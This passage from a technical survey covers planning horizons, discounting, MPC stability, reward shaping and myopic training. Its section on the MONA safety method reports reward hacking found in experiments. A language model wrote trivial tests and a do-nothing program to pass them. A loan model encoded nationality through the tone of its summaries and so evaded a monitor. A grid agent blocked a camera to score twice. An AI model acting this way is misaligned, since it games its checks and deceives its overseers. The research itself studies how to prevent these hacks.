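Replanning limits the errors caused by an inaccurate model, because each plan starts from the measured state instead of the predicted one. It also moves the end of the plan forward by one step each time, so the agent never reaches it.

In the running example with γ = 1, a planner without a terminal value needs a five-step plan to go right, just as a fixed-horizon learner needs five steps remaining. If the planner correctly values s₁ at 2, a one-step plan is enough.

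### A control example

Suppose a controller must keep a system's state x near zero by choosing an input u at each step. The next state is 2x + u, so the state doubles if u is zero. Each step has a cost, or negative reward, of x² + u².

Suppose the controller plans one step and adds a terminal cost of p times the square of the next state. It then minimizes

x² + u² + p(2x + u)².

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u + p(2x + u) = 0, so

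u = −2px/(1+p), and the next state is 2x/(1+p).

Substituting this back gives a minimum cost of [1 + 4p/(1+p)]x². This is again a number times x², so it can serve as the terminal cost for a plan one step longer. Starting from p = 0 (no terminal cost) and applying the formula repeatedly gives coefficients of 1, 3, 4, 4.2 and so on. The table shows what happens if the controller replans at every step.

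| Steps planned | p used for the first action | Next state | Total cost over an unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2x | Infinite |
| 2 | 1 | x | Infinite |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5x | 4.333x² |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4x | 4.238x² |
| No limit | 4.236 | 0.382x | 4.236x² |

A one-step planner sets u = 0, because any input adds to the cost immediately and its benefit comes one step later, beyond the planning horizon. The two-step planner holds the state constant and incurs a cost of 2x² on every step forever. The three-step planner halves the state on each step, and its total cost is only 2.3% above the minimum.

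The last row uses the value of p that the formula leaves unchanged. Setting p = 1 + 4p/(1+p) gives p² − 4p − 1 = 0, so p = 2 + √5 ≈ 4.236. A planner that looks one step ahead with 4.236x² as its terminal cost therefore multiplies the state by 2/5.236 ≈ 0.382 at every step, exactly as the optimal planner with no horizon limit would. Without a terminal cost, the same one-step planner lets the state double at every step.

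Planning over a short window can also produce good results long after the window ends. With the three-step planner, the state shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size after ten steps, although no plan covers more than three. This works because shrinking the state brings a benefit within three steps, unlike going right in the running example.

### Discounting the same system

Instead of limiting the plan, the designer could let the controller plan without limit and discount later costs. The terminal cost is then multiplied by γ, so the same algebra gives

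p = 1 + 4γp/(1 + γp), with a next state of 2x/(1 + γp).

The state shrinks only if γp is greater than 1. At the boundary, where γp = 1, the first equation gives p = 3, so γ = 1/3. Discounting therefore fails to stabilize the system when γ is 1/3 or less. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) reports the same result for this system.

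| γ | Next state under the best discounted policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2x |
| 0.2 | 1.38x |
| 1/3 | x |
| 0.5 | 0.72x |
| 0.9 | 0.42x |
| 1 | 0.38x |

With γ = 0.2, this policy is optimal even though the state grows about 25-fold in ten steps. Each step's cost is 1.91 times the previous one, but its weight is only a fifth as large, so the weighted costs shrink and their sum is finite. Doing nothing makes the undiscounted cost grow fourfold per step, so even that has a finite discounted cost when γ is below 1/4. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) describes training methods that start with a γ so low that doing nothing is an acceptable first policy, then raise γ gradually until the policy stabilizes the real system.

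A higher γ is not always safer. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-variable example in which the best discounted controller is stable for γ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above that. At γ = 0 the controller does nothing and the system settles by itself. At slightly higher values, the controller reduces near-term costs in a way that makes the state grow. As with the hazard fork, testing only the two ends of the range would miss this instability.

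With a known linear model, an engineer can check stability directly by calculating whether the controlled state grows or shrinks. For learned policies, researchers often look instead for a Lyapunov function, a positive quantity that falls on every step until the system reaches its target. A value function is a natural candidate, but discounting weakens the guarantee. For the one-variable system, a standard test of this kind confirms stability only for γ above 0.809, while the true threshold is 1/3, so a policy that fails the test may still be stable. Long and colleagues allow the quantity to rise temporarily if a weighted average over several steps falls. This lowers the confirmed threshold to 0.623 with two steps, and it approaches 1/3 with more steps.

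### Game search and the horizon effect

The designer of a chess program also has to choose how far ahead it looks. A depth-limited search considers the program's possible moves, the opponent's replies, the program's next moves, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the final positions with an evaluation function, which in the simplest case counts the pieces on each side. It then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each player picks their own best move. The program makes the first move of the best line and searches again after the opponent replies. Hutter treats this as a moving window with a heuristic reward at the end.

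In 1973, the computer scientist Hans Berliner described a characteristic error of such programs, which he called the horizon effect: a program can count a delayed loss as an avoided one. Suppose the program's bishop, worth three pawns, cannot escape capture, and the program searches three moves deep, covering its own move, the reply and its next move. It can also offer a pawn while making a threat that forces the opponent to use a move to take the pawn.

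| Program's choice | Score at depth three | Score after the opponent's next capture |
|---|---|---|
| Let the bishop go | −3 | −3 |
| Offer the pawn first | −1 | −4 |

The program offers the pawn because this pushes the loss of the bishop just beyond the end of the search. On its next turn, it faces the same problem with one pawn fewer, and it may offer another. It can lose several pawns this way before losing the bishop anyway.

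Programmers responded by searching unstable positions more deeply. In a quiescence search, the program keeps searching while important captures are possible and scores the position only once it is quiet. In the example, the program now finds the score of −4, so it accepts the loss of the bishop and keeps its pawn.

Extending the search through captures doesn't remove the horizon, because the program can still miss a slow threat, such as a pawn that needs six quiet moves to become a queen. It also means that a program with a nominal depth of three may search some lines much deeper, so anyone relying on a depth limit should check the code for such extensions.

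### Plans that are never carried out

A moving window can also make an agent postpone a reward forever, as it did with the jump in the Last Moment problem. Suppose an agent can cash in once, at any time t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, for a reward of t + 1. At time t, a planner with a three-step window can cash in now for t + 1, on the next step for t + 2, or on the last step of its plan for t + 3, so it plans to wait until the last step. One step later, the window has moved and waiting two more steps is again the best option, so the planner never cashes in.

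An agent with γ = 0.7 compares the discounted rewards at time 0.

| Time of cashing in | Reward | Discounted value at time 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.372 |

The agent plans to cash in at t = 2. At that step, it can take 3 immediately or wait one more step for 4, which is worth 2.8 after discounting, so it carries out the plan. In general, waiting one more step is worthwhile only while γ(t + 2) is greater than t + 1. With γ = 0.99, the agent waits until t = 98 and then cashes in.

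This can happen even when the rewards are bounded. *Time Consistent Discounting* gives an example in which the reward for cashing in rises towards 1 but never reaches it. An agent with a two-step window can always gain a little by planning to wait, so it waits forever and earns nothing. The paper adds that serious failures of this kind seem rare in game-playing programs, presumably because most strategic games lack this reward structure.

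The window fails because each plan assumes that the agent will follow it later. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls the resulting inconsistency an "artifact of bad planning", since the agent wrongly predicts its own actions. A planner that predicted its own delays would take the reward immediately, because it would be choosing between a reward now and none. *Time Consistent Discounting* also notes that an agent that expects to become short-sighted may give up reward to commit itself in advance to a course of action. A short window is therefore less reliable if the agent can model its own future choices.

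If the deadline were fixed at t = 2, the agent would wait until then and take a reward of 3. Without a deadline or discounting, no stopping time is best, because the agent can always get more by waiting. Hutter shows that an agent can then postpone forever, even though its planning horizon is unlimited.

A hard window gives full weight to every reward inside it and ignores all later rewards, however large, whereas a geometric discount still gives later rewards some weight. The designer therefore knows which rewards can affect a single decision. But an agent with a hard window may never carry out its current plan, so the designer cannot predict its long-run behaviour from that plan.

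Many planners both discount rewards and limit how many steps ahead they plan. The agent in the simulation by Lamont and colleagues discounted rewards and planned only ten steps ahead. The late steps of its plans included no second trip to the large reward because that reward would have arrived after the tenth step. Anyone judging by the discount factor alone would have overestimated how far ahead this agent looked.

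### Learned values at the end of a plan

A learned value added to the last state extends the horizon of a short plan, just as it does for an n-step return.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go in 2018, combines a tree search with a neural network. The network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win from a position. When the search reaches a new position, it uses the network's estimate of the winner instead of playing the game to the end. DeepMind trained this estimate on the final results of games the program played against itself. A search that ends ten moves ahead can therefore favour a move because of its effect on a result sixty moves later.

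MuZero, its successor, also learns the model that it uses for planning. For Atari games, DeepMind trained MuZero's value estimates on ten observed rewards followed by a value estimate, with γ = 0.997. This discount factor gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, far longer than the ten rewards or the depth of a typical search. TD-MPC2, a method for controlling simulated robots, uses even shorter plans, of three actions by default. It scores each plan by adding the predicted rewards to a learned value of the final state, then takes the first action of the best plan.

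In each case, search depth describes how the program calculates, not how far ahead rewards count. If a designer cuts TD-MPC2's plans from three steps to one but keeps the learned value, rewards still count almost as far ahead.

*Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested this approach on an industrial robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. With a short plan, the arm can get stuck where every small movement takes it further from the target, even though a detour would reach it. The learned value function helped the arm avoid such positions. Planning compensated for errors in the learned values and enforced the safety constraints even in situations unlike those used to train the value function.

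The control example shows how planning further ahead helps when the terminal cost is wrong. Suppose the terminal cost is 100x² instead of 4.236x². A one-step planner then uses too much control effort to bring the state almost to zero immediately, and its total cost is about 16% above the minimum. A two-step planner with the same terminal cost is only 0.3% above the minimum, because the extra step corrects much of the error before it affects the action.

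### Experiments that vary the depth

In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) used a planner that looks a limited number of steps ahead to keep a learning agent safe. Their system checks each action the agent's neural network proposes. If the action could lead to a state from which a simple backup controller can't bring the agent safely to rest, the planner chooses a different action. Earlier such systems handed control to the backup controller instead, which kept the agent safe but often left it stuck in front of an obstacle.

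The planner maximizes the discounted rewards over n steps plus γⁿ times the agent's learned value for the last state and action. In one illustration, two routes around an obstacle look equally good over those n steps, but one leads towards a puddle further on. The planner takes the other route because the learned value accounts for the puddle.

The hardest test placed the goal inside two thick, rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. In one version, the new system used five-step plans and earned an average return of 13.0, compared with −0.9 for the earlier approach. It also overrode the agent about 24 times per episode instead of 240. Banerjee and colleagues then repeated this test with horizons of one, five and nine steps.

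| Planning horizon | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 step | Much lower reward and many more overrides than with five steps |
| 5 steps | High reward and few overrides by the end of training |
| 9 steps | Reached high reward and few overrides sooner, but ended at the same level as five steps |

The results suggest that a plan has to be long enough to get the agent through the immediate danger, after which a good learned value can replace further planning. Extra depth helped most early in training, when the learned values were still poor and some agents passed the first wall and then wandered or retreated. The experiment covers only one environment, with five training runs for most of the results, and the planner had an exact model of how the walls moved. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the learned value, because the planner used one at all three horizons.

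Deeper plans take more computation. With ten possible actions per step, there are 100,000 sequences of five actions and a billion sequences of nine. The system's search examined only about 1,000 states per plan but still took about 0.4 seconds each time. In a separate test, the computation needed grew roughly exponentially with search depth.

Longer plans also depend on less reliable predictions. *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025) varied the horizon from 10 to 100 steps on simulated linear systems whose behaviour changed over time. With perfect predictions, the error per step fell exponentially as the horizon grew. With noisy predictions, it fell at first and then levelled off, so extending the horizon further added computation but little benefit.

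De-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues found that planning too far ahead can reduce performance. They simulated batteries that earn money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. As price forecasts became less reliable, the most profitable planning horizon became shorter for every type of battery. This resembles the earlier finding that a lower γ can help when a planner's model is based on little data.

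Even with perfect forecasts, extending a plan beyond some point may change nothing. The plan for a battery that can charge and discharge fully within a few hours rarely needs to include prices several days away, because the battery can complete many cycles before then. De-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues call this point the "effective planning horizon", which is different from 1/(1−γ). Slower batteries have longer effective planning horizons. An agent that behaves identically with 24-hour and 72-hour plans may still respond to later rewards in a different system.

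Chess networks that play without search are the clearest evidence that foresight isn't limited by how many moves ahead a program searches when choosing a move. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to predict the scores that Stockfish, a strong chess program, gave to possible moves. Their program uses the network to score every legal move and plays the one with the best score, without considering replies. It achieved a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

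Stockfish had calculated the training scores by searching many moves ahead, so the network learned the results of that search without repeating it. In an overwhelmingly winning position, many moves receive nearly the same score, so the program may switch between winning plans instead of finishing the game, a weakness that resembles postponement.

In the system of Banerjee and colleagues, the neural network similarly learns from the planner's actions during training and gradually needs fewer corrections. If the planner were removed afterwards, the system would consider fewer steps when it acts, but the network would keep what it learned from the plans.

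### Stability and performance guarantees

Control theorists have worked out how long a plan must be to stabilize a system and keep its cost near the minimum. For plans without a terminal value, early results showed only that a sufficiently long horizon works. *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon* (2010) gave an explicit formula for how much the resulting cost can exceed the minimum. Köhler, Zeilinger and Grüne (2021), in *Stability and performance analysis of NMPC*, extended this work to more general costs.

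Their bounds use a number Γ, chosen so that the best total cost from a state is never more than Γ times the lowest possible cost of the next step. In the control example, the best total cost is 4.236x² and the lowest cost of one step is x², so Γ = 4.236. The simplest bound guarantees stability if

N > 1 + Γ².

This gives N > 18.9, or at least 19 steps, although three are enough. A sharper bound also uses the best cost for each shorter horizon, which is x² for one step, 3x² for two, 4x² for three and so on. This bound guarantees stability with six or more steps.

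The sharper bound also limits the total cost to about 13 times the minimum with six steps and about twice the minimum with eight. The actual cost with six steps exceeds the minimum by less than one part in a million. The bounds are loose here because they cover every system with the same cost ratios, including much less favourable ones. They can show that a horizon is long enough, but a horizon may still work well when they don't show this.

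Many engineers add terminal conditions to get a guarantee with a shorter plan. These may be a terminal cost, a requirement that the plan end in a region where a known controller is stable, or both. Köhler and colleagues show that a suitable terminal cost reduces the required horizon, while one that is too large worsens performance, as in the 100x² example. Requiring the plan to end in a given region also rules out starting states that can't reach it in time. *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) uses a longer horizon without terminal conditions, both for this reason and because a terminal cost makes the gap to the best policy harder to estimate.

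When the terminal value is learned, its accuracy matters more. Banerjee and colleagues prove that if the search finds the best plan, its first action loses at most

2Bγⁿ

compared with the best action, where B is the largest error in the learned value at the end of any n-step plan. With γ = 0.5, nine steps of planning reduce this limit to 0.2% of 2B. With γ = 0.99, nine steps reduce it only to 91%, and it takes 69 steps to halve it. For an agent with a long effective horizon, a short plan therefore guarantees little unless the learned values are good. Planning without a terminal value is the special case in which the estimate is zero everywhere, so B is as large as the value of everything beyond the plan.

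Two papers from 2026 extend such guarantees. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* gives bounds that depend jointly on γ, the planning horizon and the model error. Earlier bounds generally weakened as the horizon grew and failed when it was unlimited, but these still apply. *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* takes the terminal cost from an existing policy and limits how much worse the planner can perform than that policy. If the existing policy is good at pursuing long-term goals, a planner that uses its values inherits much of that ability.

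These results all put a lower bound on long-term performance, but someone limiting a horizon for safety would need an upper bound, which none of them provides.

### Checking how far a planner looks

The control example can be used to test a planner, because each horizon without a terminal value multiplies the state by a known number: 2 for one step, 1 for two and 0.5 for three. The designer can run the planner on this system with γ = 1 and compare its multiplier with these values. If a supposedly one-step planner shrinks the state, something in the program is adding value from beyond the plan. A multiplier near 0.38 indicates an accurate terminal value. The program needs its normal training first, because a newly initialized value network has no long-term information to add.

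For a hard limit, the designer should set the terminal value to exactly zero and check that the search doesn't extend some lines beyond the stated depth. The source of the candidate plans also matters, because a policy trained on long-term returns can steer the search towards actions with long-term benefits even when the score covers only a few steps. AlphaZero's network, for example, suggests which moves to search, and TD-MPC2 uses a learned policy to propose some of its action sequences. The effect is strongest when several plans have nearly equal scores or the search examines only a small fraction of the possibilities. In small problems, the designer can remove this influence, except in ties, by searching all action sequences. In larger ones, the designer can draw candidates at random or use a policy trained with the same short horizon.

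## Rewards that already contain long-term information

A learner with γ = 0, or a one-step planner without a terminal value, can still take long-term outcomes into account if the next reward includes a forecast of later ones, as the podcast scores at Spotify did. The forecast serves the same purpose as a value estimate in a bootstrapped target, but someone who checks only γ, the critic and the time limit will miss it.

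### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add rewards, called shaping rewards, to guide a learner towards a distant goal. A badly chosen shaping reward can change which policy is best. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an undiscounted example in which each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward has a reward of 2 and a move back still has a reward of −1. The agent can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 each round trip. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had this problem with an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

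Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such errors to the form of the shaping reward. In their method, the designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential in Klassen's example rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a move forward earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a move back earns −1 − 3 = −4. Moving forward and then back earns a total of −2, the same as without shaping.

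The method also works with discounting. Over n steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(S₁) − Φ(S₀)] + γ[γΦ(S₂) − Φ(S₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(Sₙ) − Φ(S₀),

because each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the episode ends in a state with zero potential, only −Φ(S₀) remains. In an endless task with γ < 1 and bounded potentials, the other term shrinks to zero. Either way, shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by Φ(s), so the ranking of actions stays the same. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for γ = 1, which is that shaping rewards should add up to zero around any cycle.

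Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that has no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its action values. Shaping therefore gives a long-horizon learner an initial value estimate that later data can correct.

This guarantee doesn't hold for a learner that counts only the next n rewards. The term γⁿΦ(Sₙ) then stays in the total and acts as a terminal value. With n = 1, the learner maximizes

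r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential is the optimal value function v\*, the expected value of this expression is q\*(s, a) − v\*(s), where q\* is the optimal action value. This is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so the action with the highest expected immediate reward is also the best in the long run. The table applies this to the running example, with optimal values computed at γ = 0.99.

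| Action in s₀ | Original reward | 0.99 × Φ(next state) | −Φ(s₀) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | −1.92 | −0.92 |
| Right | 0 | 1.92 | −1.92 | 0 |

A learner with γ = 0 now goes right. The potential doesn't have to be accurate. The term −Φ(s₀) is the same for both actions, so the learner goes right whenever 0.99Φ(s₁) is greater than 1. A potential for s₁ of just over half its true value of 1.94 is enough.

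In this example, the learner's discount factor is 0, but the shaping formula uses 0.99. If the formula also used 0, the shaping reward would be −Φ(s₀) for both actions and the agent would go left. Anyone reviewing the code should therefore check whether the shaping reward uses the learner's γ or a separate constant.

### Lowering γ and adding the missing value to the reward

Potential-based shaping doesn't necessarily speed up learning, because an algorithm that keeps its original γ still has to work out the long-term effects of its actions. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, lower the discount factor and add the missing long-term value to the reward. Their method starts with a heuristic h(s), which is a guess at the optimal value of each state, and a mixing weight λ from 0 to 1 (unrelated to the λ in λ-returns). The learner then uses

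reward: r + (1−λ)γh(s′)
discount factor: λγ

Setting λ = 1 gives the original problem, and setting λ = 0 gives a contextual bandit. The table shows the value of going right in the running example for γ = 0.99 and three heuristics. Going left is always worth 1.

| λ | Learner's discount factor | h is exact | h is half the true value | h is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.92 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 1.92 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
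| 1 | 0.99 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.92 |

With an exact heuristic, the learner's discount factor makes no difference. If the heuristic is zero, the method only lowers γ, and the agent goes left unless λ is high enough. With the half-sized heuristic, the learner with λ = 0.5 chooses the better action, but the bandit learner narrowly fails to.

A heuristic needs to rank the states well, but it does not have to come from a good policy. In a ten-state chain, Cheng and colleagues compared the values of a random policy with those of a short-sighted policy. The random policy earned even less from the starting state than the short-sighted one, but its values rose and fell in the same places as the optimal values. With λ = 0.5, the heuristic from the random policy led to the optimal policy, while the heuristic from the short-sighted policy did not.

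Cheng and colleagues gradually raise λ during training, so the learner relies less on the heuristic and more on its own long-horizon estimates. A low discount factor at the start of such training is therefore temporary, and even then the agent may be acting on long-term value.

In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) learn a new reward from data. They want the policy that is best for this reward under a low γ to also earn the highest undiscounted total of the original rewards. One simple solution is to divide the reward t steps after the start by γᵗ, which cancels the discount. In the running example with γ = 0.5, the final reward of 2 becomes 2/0.5⁴ = 32, which is discounted to 2 at the start.

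This division is impossible when γ = 0, and Tessler and Mannor prove that no reward can then preserve the ranking of all paths. Suppose the agent can go to E for a reward of 1, or to B for 0 and then to either C for 2 or D for −1. The paths through C and D both start with the move to B, so with γ = 0 they get the same score at the start. The agent can still follow the best policy without this full ranking, because it only has to make the right choice at each step. If the new reward for entering B is 2, the agent goes to B and then to C, which has a higher immediate reward than D.

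Tessler and Mannor train a network on pairs of recorded stretches of experience to assign new rewards, so that the stretch with the higher original total also gets the higher discounted total. They tested this on the Hopper robot, with episodes of 1,000 steps and five training runs per setting. The table shows the average undiscounted score.

| γ | Effective horizon | Score with the original reward | Score with the learned reward |
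|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 | 801 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 1 | No limit | 1,474 | 1,331 |

At γ = 0.97, the learned reward more than tripled the score. At γ = 0.98, it nearly matched the best result for the original reward, which required twice the effective horizon. Results varied a lot between runs, especially at low γ. The method didn't help at γ = 1, which Tessler and Mannor attribute to unstable learning.

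The new reward has to contain more long-term information as γ falls. Tessler and Mannor calculated such rewards exactly for a small grid with a distracting puddle. An agent with the original reward and a γ below about 0.7 stayed in the puddle instead of walking to the goal. With the new rewards for such low values of γ, even an agent with γ = 0 could reach the goal.

### Rewards from human trainers

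When a person watches an agent and presses a button to reward good moves, the reward also reflects the person's forecast of where each move will lead. An agent that maximizes only the next reward can therefore still reach a distant goal, because the trainer rewards steps towards it.

High discount factors are risky when people give the rewards. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that people tend to give more reward than punishment. In two earlier experiments with 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, including several whose agents played Tetris very badly. An agent that values later rewards can exploit this by repeating a "positive circuit", Knox and Stone's term for a loop of moves that earns more praise than criticism.

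Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step away, and reaching the goal ends the episode. One step from the goal, an agent can finish for a reward of 1 or step away and back forever for a discounted return of (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²).

| γ | Finish | Keep stepping back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |

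The loop is the better choice when γ is above about 0.82. Trainers could prevent this by punishing backward steps as strongly as they reward forward ones, but few do so unless told to.

Knox and Stone tested this with online volunteers who trained a simulated robot to cross a grid in a minimum of 19 moves. Each volunteer trained an agent with one of five discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. Success fell as γ rose. The difference from γ = 0 was statistically significant at 0.9 and 1, but not at 0.7, with seven to ten trainers per group. Overall, 86.6% of the trainers created positive circuits. Some trainers adapted, and most of those with γ at 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward.

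These results favour myopic learning when episodes end at the goal. When Knox and Stone returned the agent to the start after it reached the goal, so that rewards continued, agents generally did well at every γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, trainers could also teach the location of the goal instead of each move, which helped the agent cope with changes to the grid. With γ = 0, the agent does not look ahead, so the trainer has to judge every step with the long term in mind.

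### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this division of labour as a safety method to address reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent needs at least two steps to obtain the reward. For example, it might first disable a check and later exploit its absence. Overseers may not recognize such a plan, so they can't reliably punish it.

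MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, chooses the action that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The learner uses γ = 0, so later rewards don't reinforce an earlier step that made them possible. It takes such a step only if the step's immediate reward or approval is high enough. The overseer must not base the approval on what the action actually causes later.

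If the approval equals the optimal value of the next state, MONA finds the optimal policy, for the same reason as in the shaping example. If it equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does at least as well as the expert. An agent with γ = 0 can therefore have superhuman long-term performance in principle, though it mostly can't learn plans that the overseer doesn't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of such a plan in AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players at the time.

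The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods in each. The first two environments have only two steps and use the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

**Writing tests and code.** The model first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program. The first reward depends on whether the tests are valid and correct, but not on how much they cover. The second depends mainly on how many of these tests the program passes. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote programs that earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

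**Judging loan applications.** The model summarizes an application and then decides on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality in the summary. In the artificial data, cash flow predicts the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. Correct decisions earn 1 and wrong ones −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this level without alerting the monitor. It wrote more negative summaries for applicants of one nationality, then used the tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the same change had little effect on it.

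In one test of MONA, an agent on a small grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect one box per episode. The agent can score twice if it first blocks the camera's view with a box. Agents that optimized over enough steps learned to block the camera, while agents trained with MONA learned to push in one box. MONA's approval signal came from the values of a policy that already behaved as intended, with varying amounts of random noise added. With more noise, agents needed a longer optimization horizon to do the task well.

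The loan experiment shows that reward from the second step can teach hidden signalling, but not that the monitor caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which meant that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still avoided mentioning nationality and conveyed it through tone, probably because it was reluctant to discuss nationality before this training.

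A further experiment, on auctions, was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected agents trained across several auctions to agree on low bids, but expected agents trained on one auction at a time to compete. Both groups competed, so there was no long-horizon behaviour for MONA to prevent.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, the model could write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, because approval is part of its immediate reward. Smaller steps make each action easier to judge but give the overseer more actions to evaluate.

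Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*, which Farquhar and colleagues cite, describes the risk that a model learns to pursue goals through its own reasoning. MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks, but a model may still attempt them for other reasons. For the systems of 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended trying more monitoring before MONA, which they presented as preparation for much more capable systems.

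### When approval depends on outcomes

Checking what happens next could improve the overseer's estimates, and Farquhar and colleagues tested this approach in the loan task. They gave each summary to a separate copy of the model, which did not learn during the experiment, and used the reward for that copy's decision as the approval.

The hack returned even though the learner still optimized only one step, because the reward for the summary now included the result of the next decision. The summarizer learned to convey nationality through tone, and the fixed copy responded to the tone when it made its decision. Using a different decision-maker prevented the summarizer from coordinating with the agent's own later step, but it could still learn how to influence the copy.

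Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of approval | Does it use outcomes? | What it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer judges whether the action would help with the overseer's own plan | No | Little, but it also excludes good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | No | Actions that only look useful |
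| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | Not directly | Hacks that forecasters expect to earn a high reward |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | Yes | Hacks that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Yes | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| The overseer uses the final reward from the real environment | Yes | The same hacks as ordinary reinforcement learning |

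### Tracing the forecast to its source

The forecast in a reward that contains long-term information can come from a person's judgment or from measured consequences. A potential based on a designer's estimate of the distance to the goal comes from judgment. Tessler and Mannor's learned rewards and the values of a learned critic come from measured totals. Cheng and colleagues' heuristics can come from either source. The source matters when judging the reward because a reward based on measured consequences can favour a plan that nobody understood or intended, even if the learner's γ is zero.

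When one model produces the approval, it can be hard to tell whether the long-term information comes from forecasts or from observed outcomes. A reward model trained on people's ratings of single actions contains their forecasts, but it also contains outcomes if the raters saw how each episode ended. Raters who never see the current outcome can still learn from earlier episodes which actions tend to score well. The prediction market in the table shows that it also matters what people were asked to forecast. Traders who predict the measured reward may favour a hack, while an overseer who asks whether the action serves the intended purpose has a reason to reject it.

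A designer can test whether the reward for an action depends on measured consequences by changing a later outcome without telling the people or models that provide the approval. In the running example, the designer would raise the final reward from 2 to 1,000, collect new data and repeat any training of the reward model. If the reward for going right in s₀ changes, it depends on the measured outcome. If it doesn't, the approval may still favour going right because the overseer expects something good at the end of the path. A designer who wants the agent to ignore the later reward altogether has to leave out the approval as well.

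## Long-term behaviour from learners with a discount factor of zero

Even when γ is zero and the reward contains no forecast, training can produce an agent that gives up reward now for more reward later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike demonstrated this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), using a game small enough to check by hand. They were concerned about systems that do better by changing their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks could improve its score by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. A learner that counts only the immediate reward should have no incentive to do this, because the benefit comes later.

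### A game against one's own previous action

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Krueger and colleagues replaced the other player with the agent's own previous action, which the agent can't observe.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
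| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

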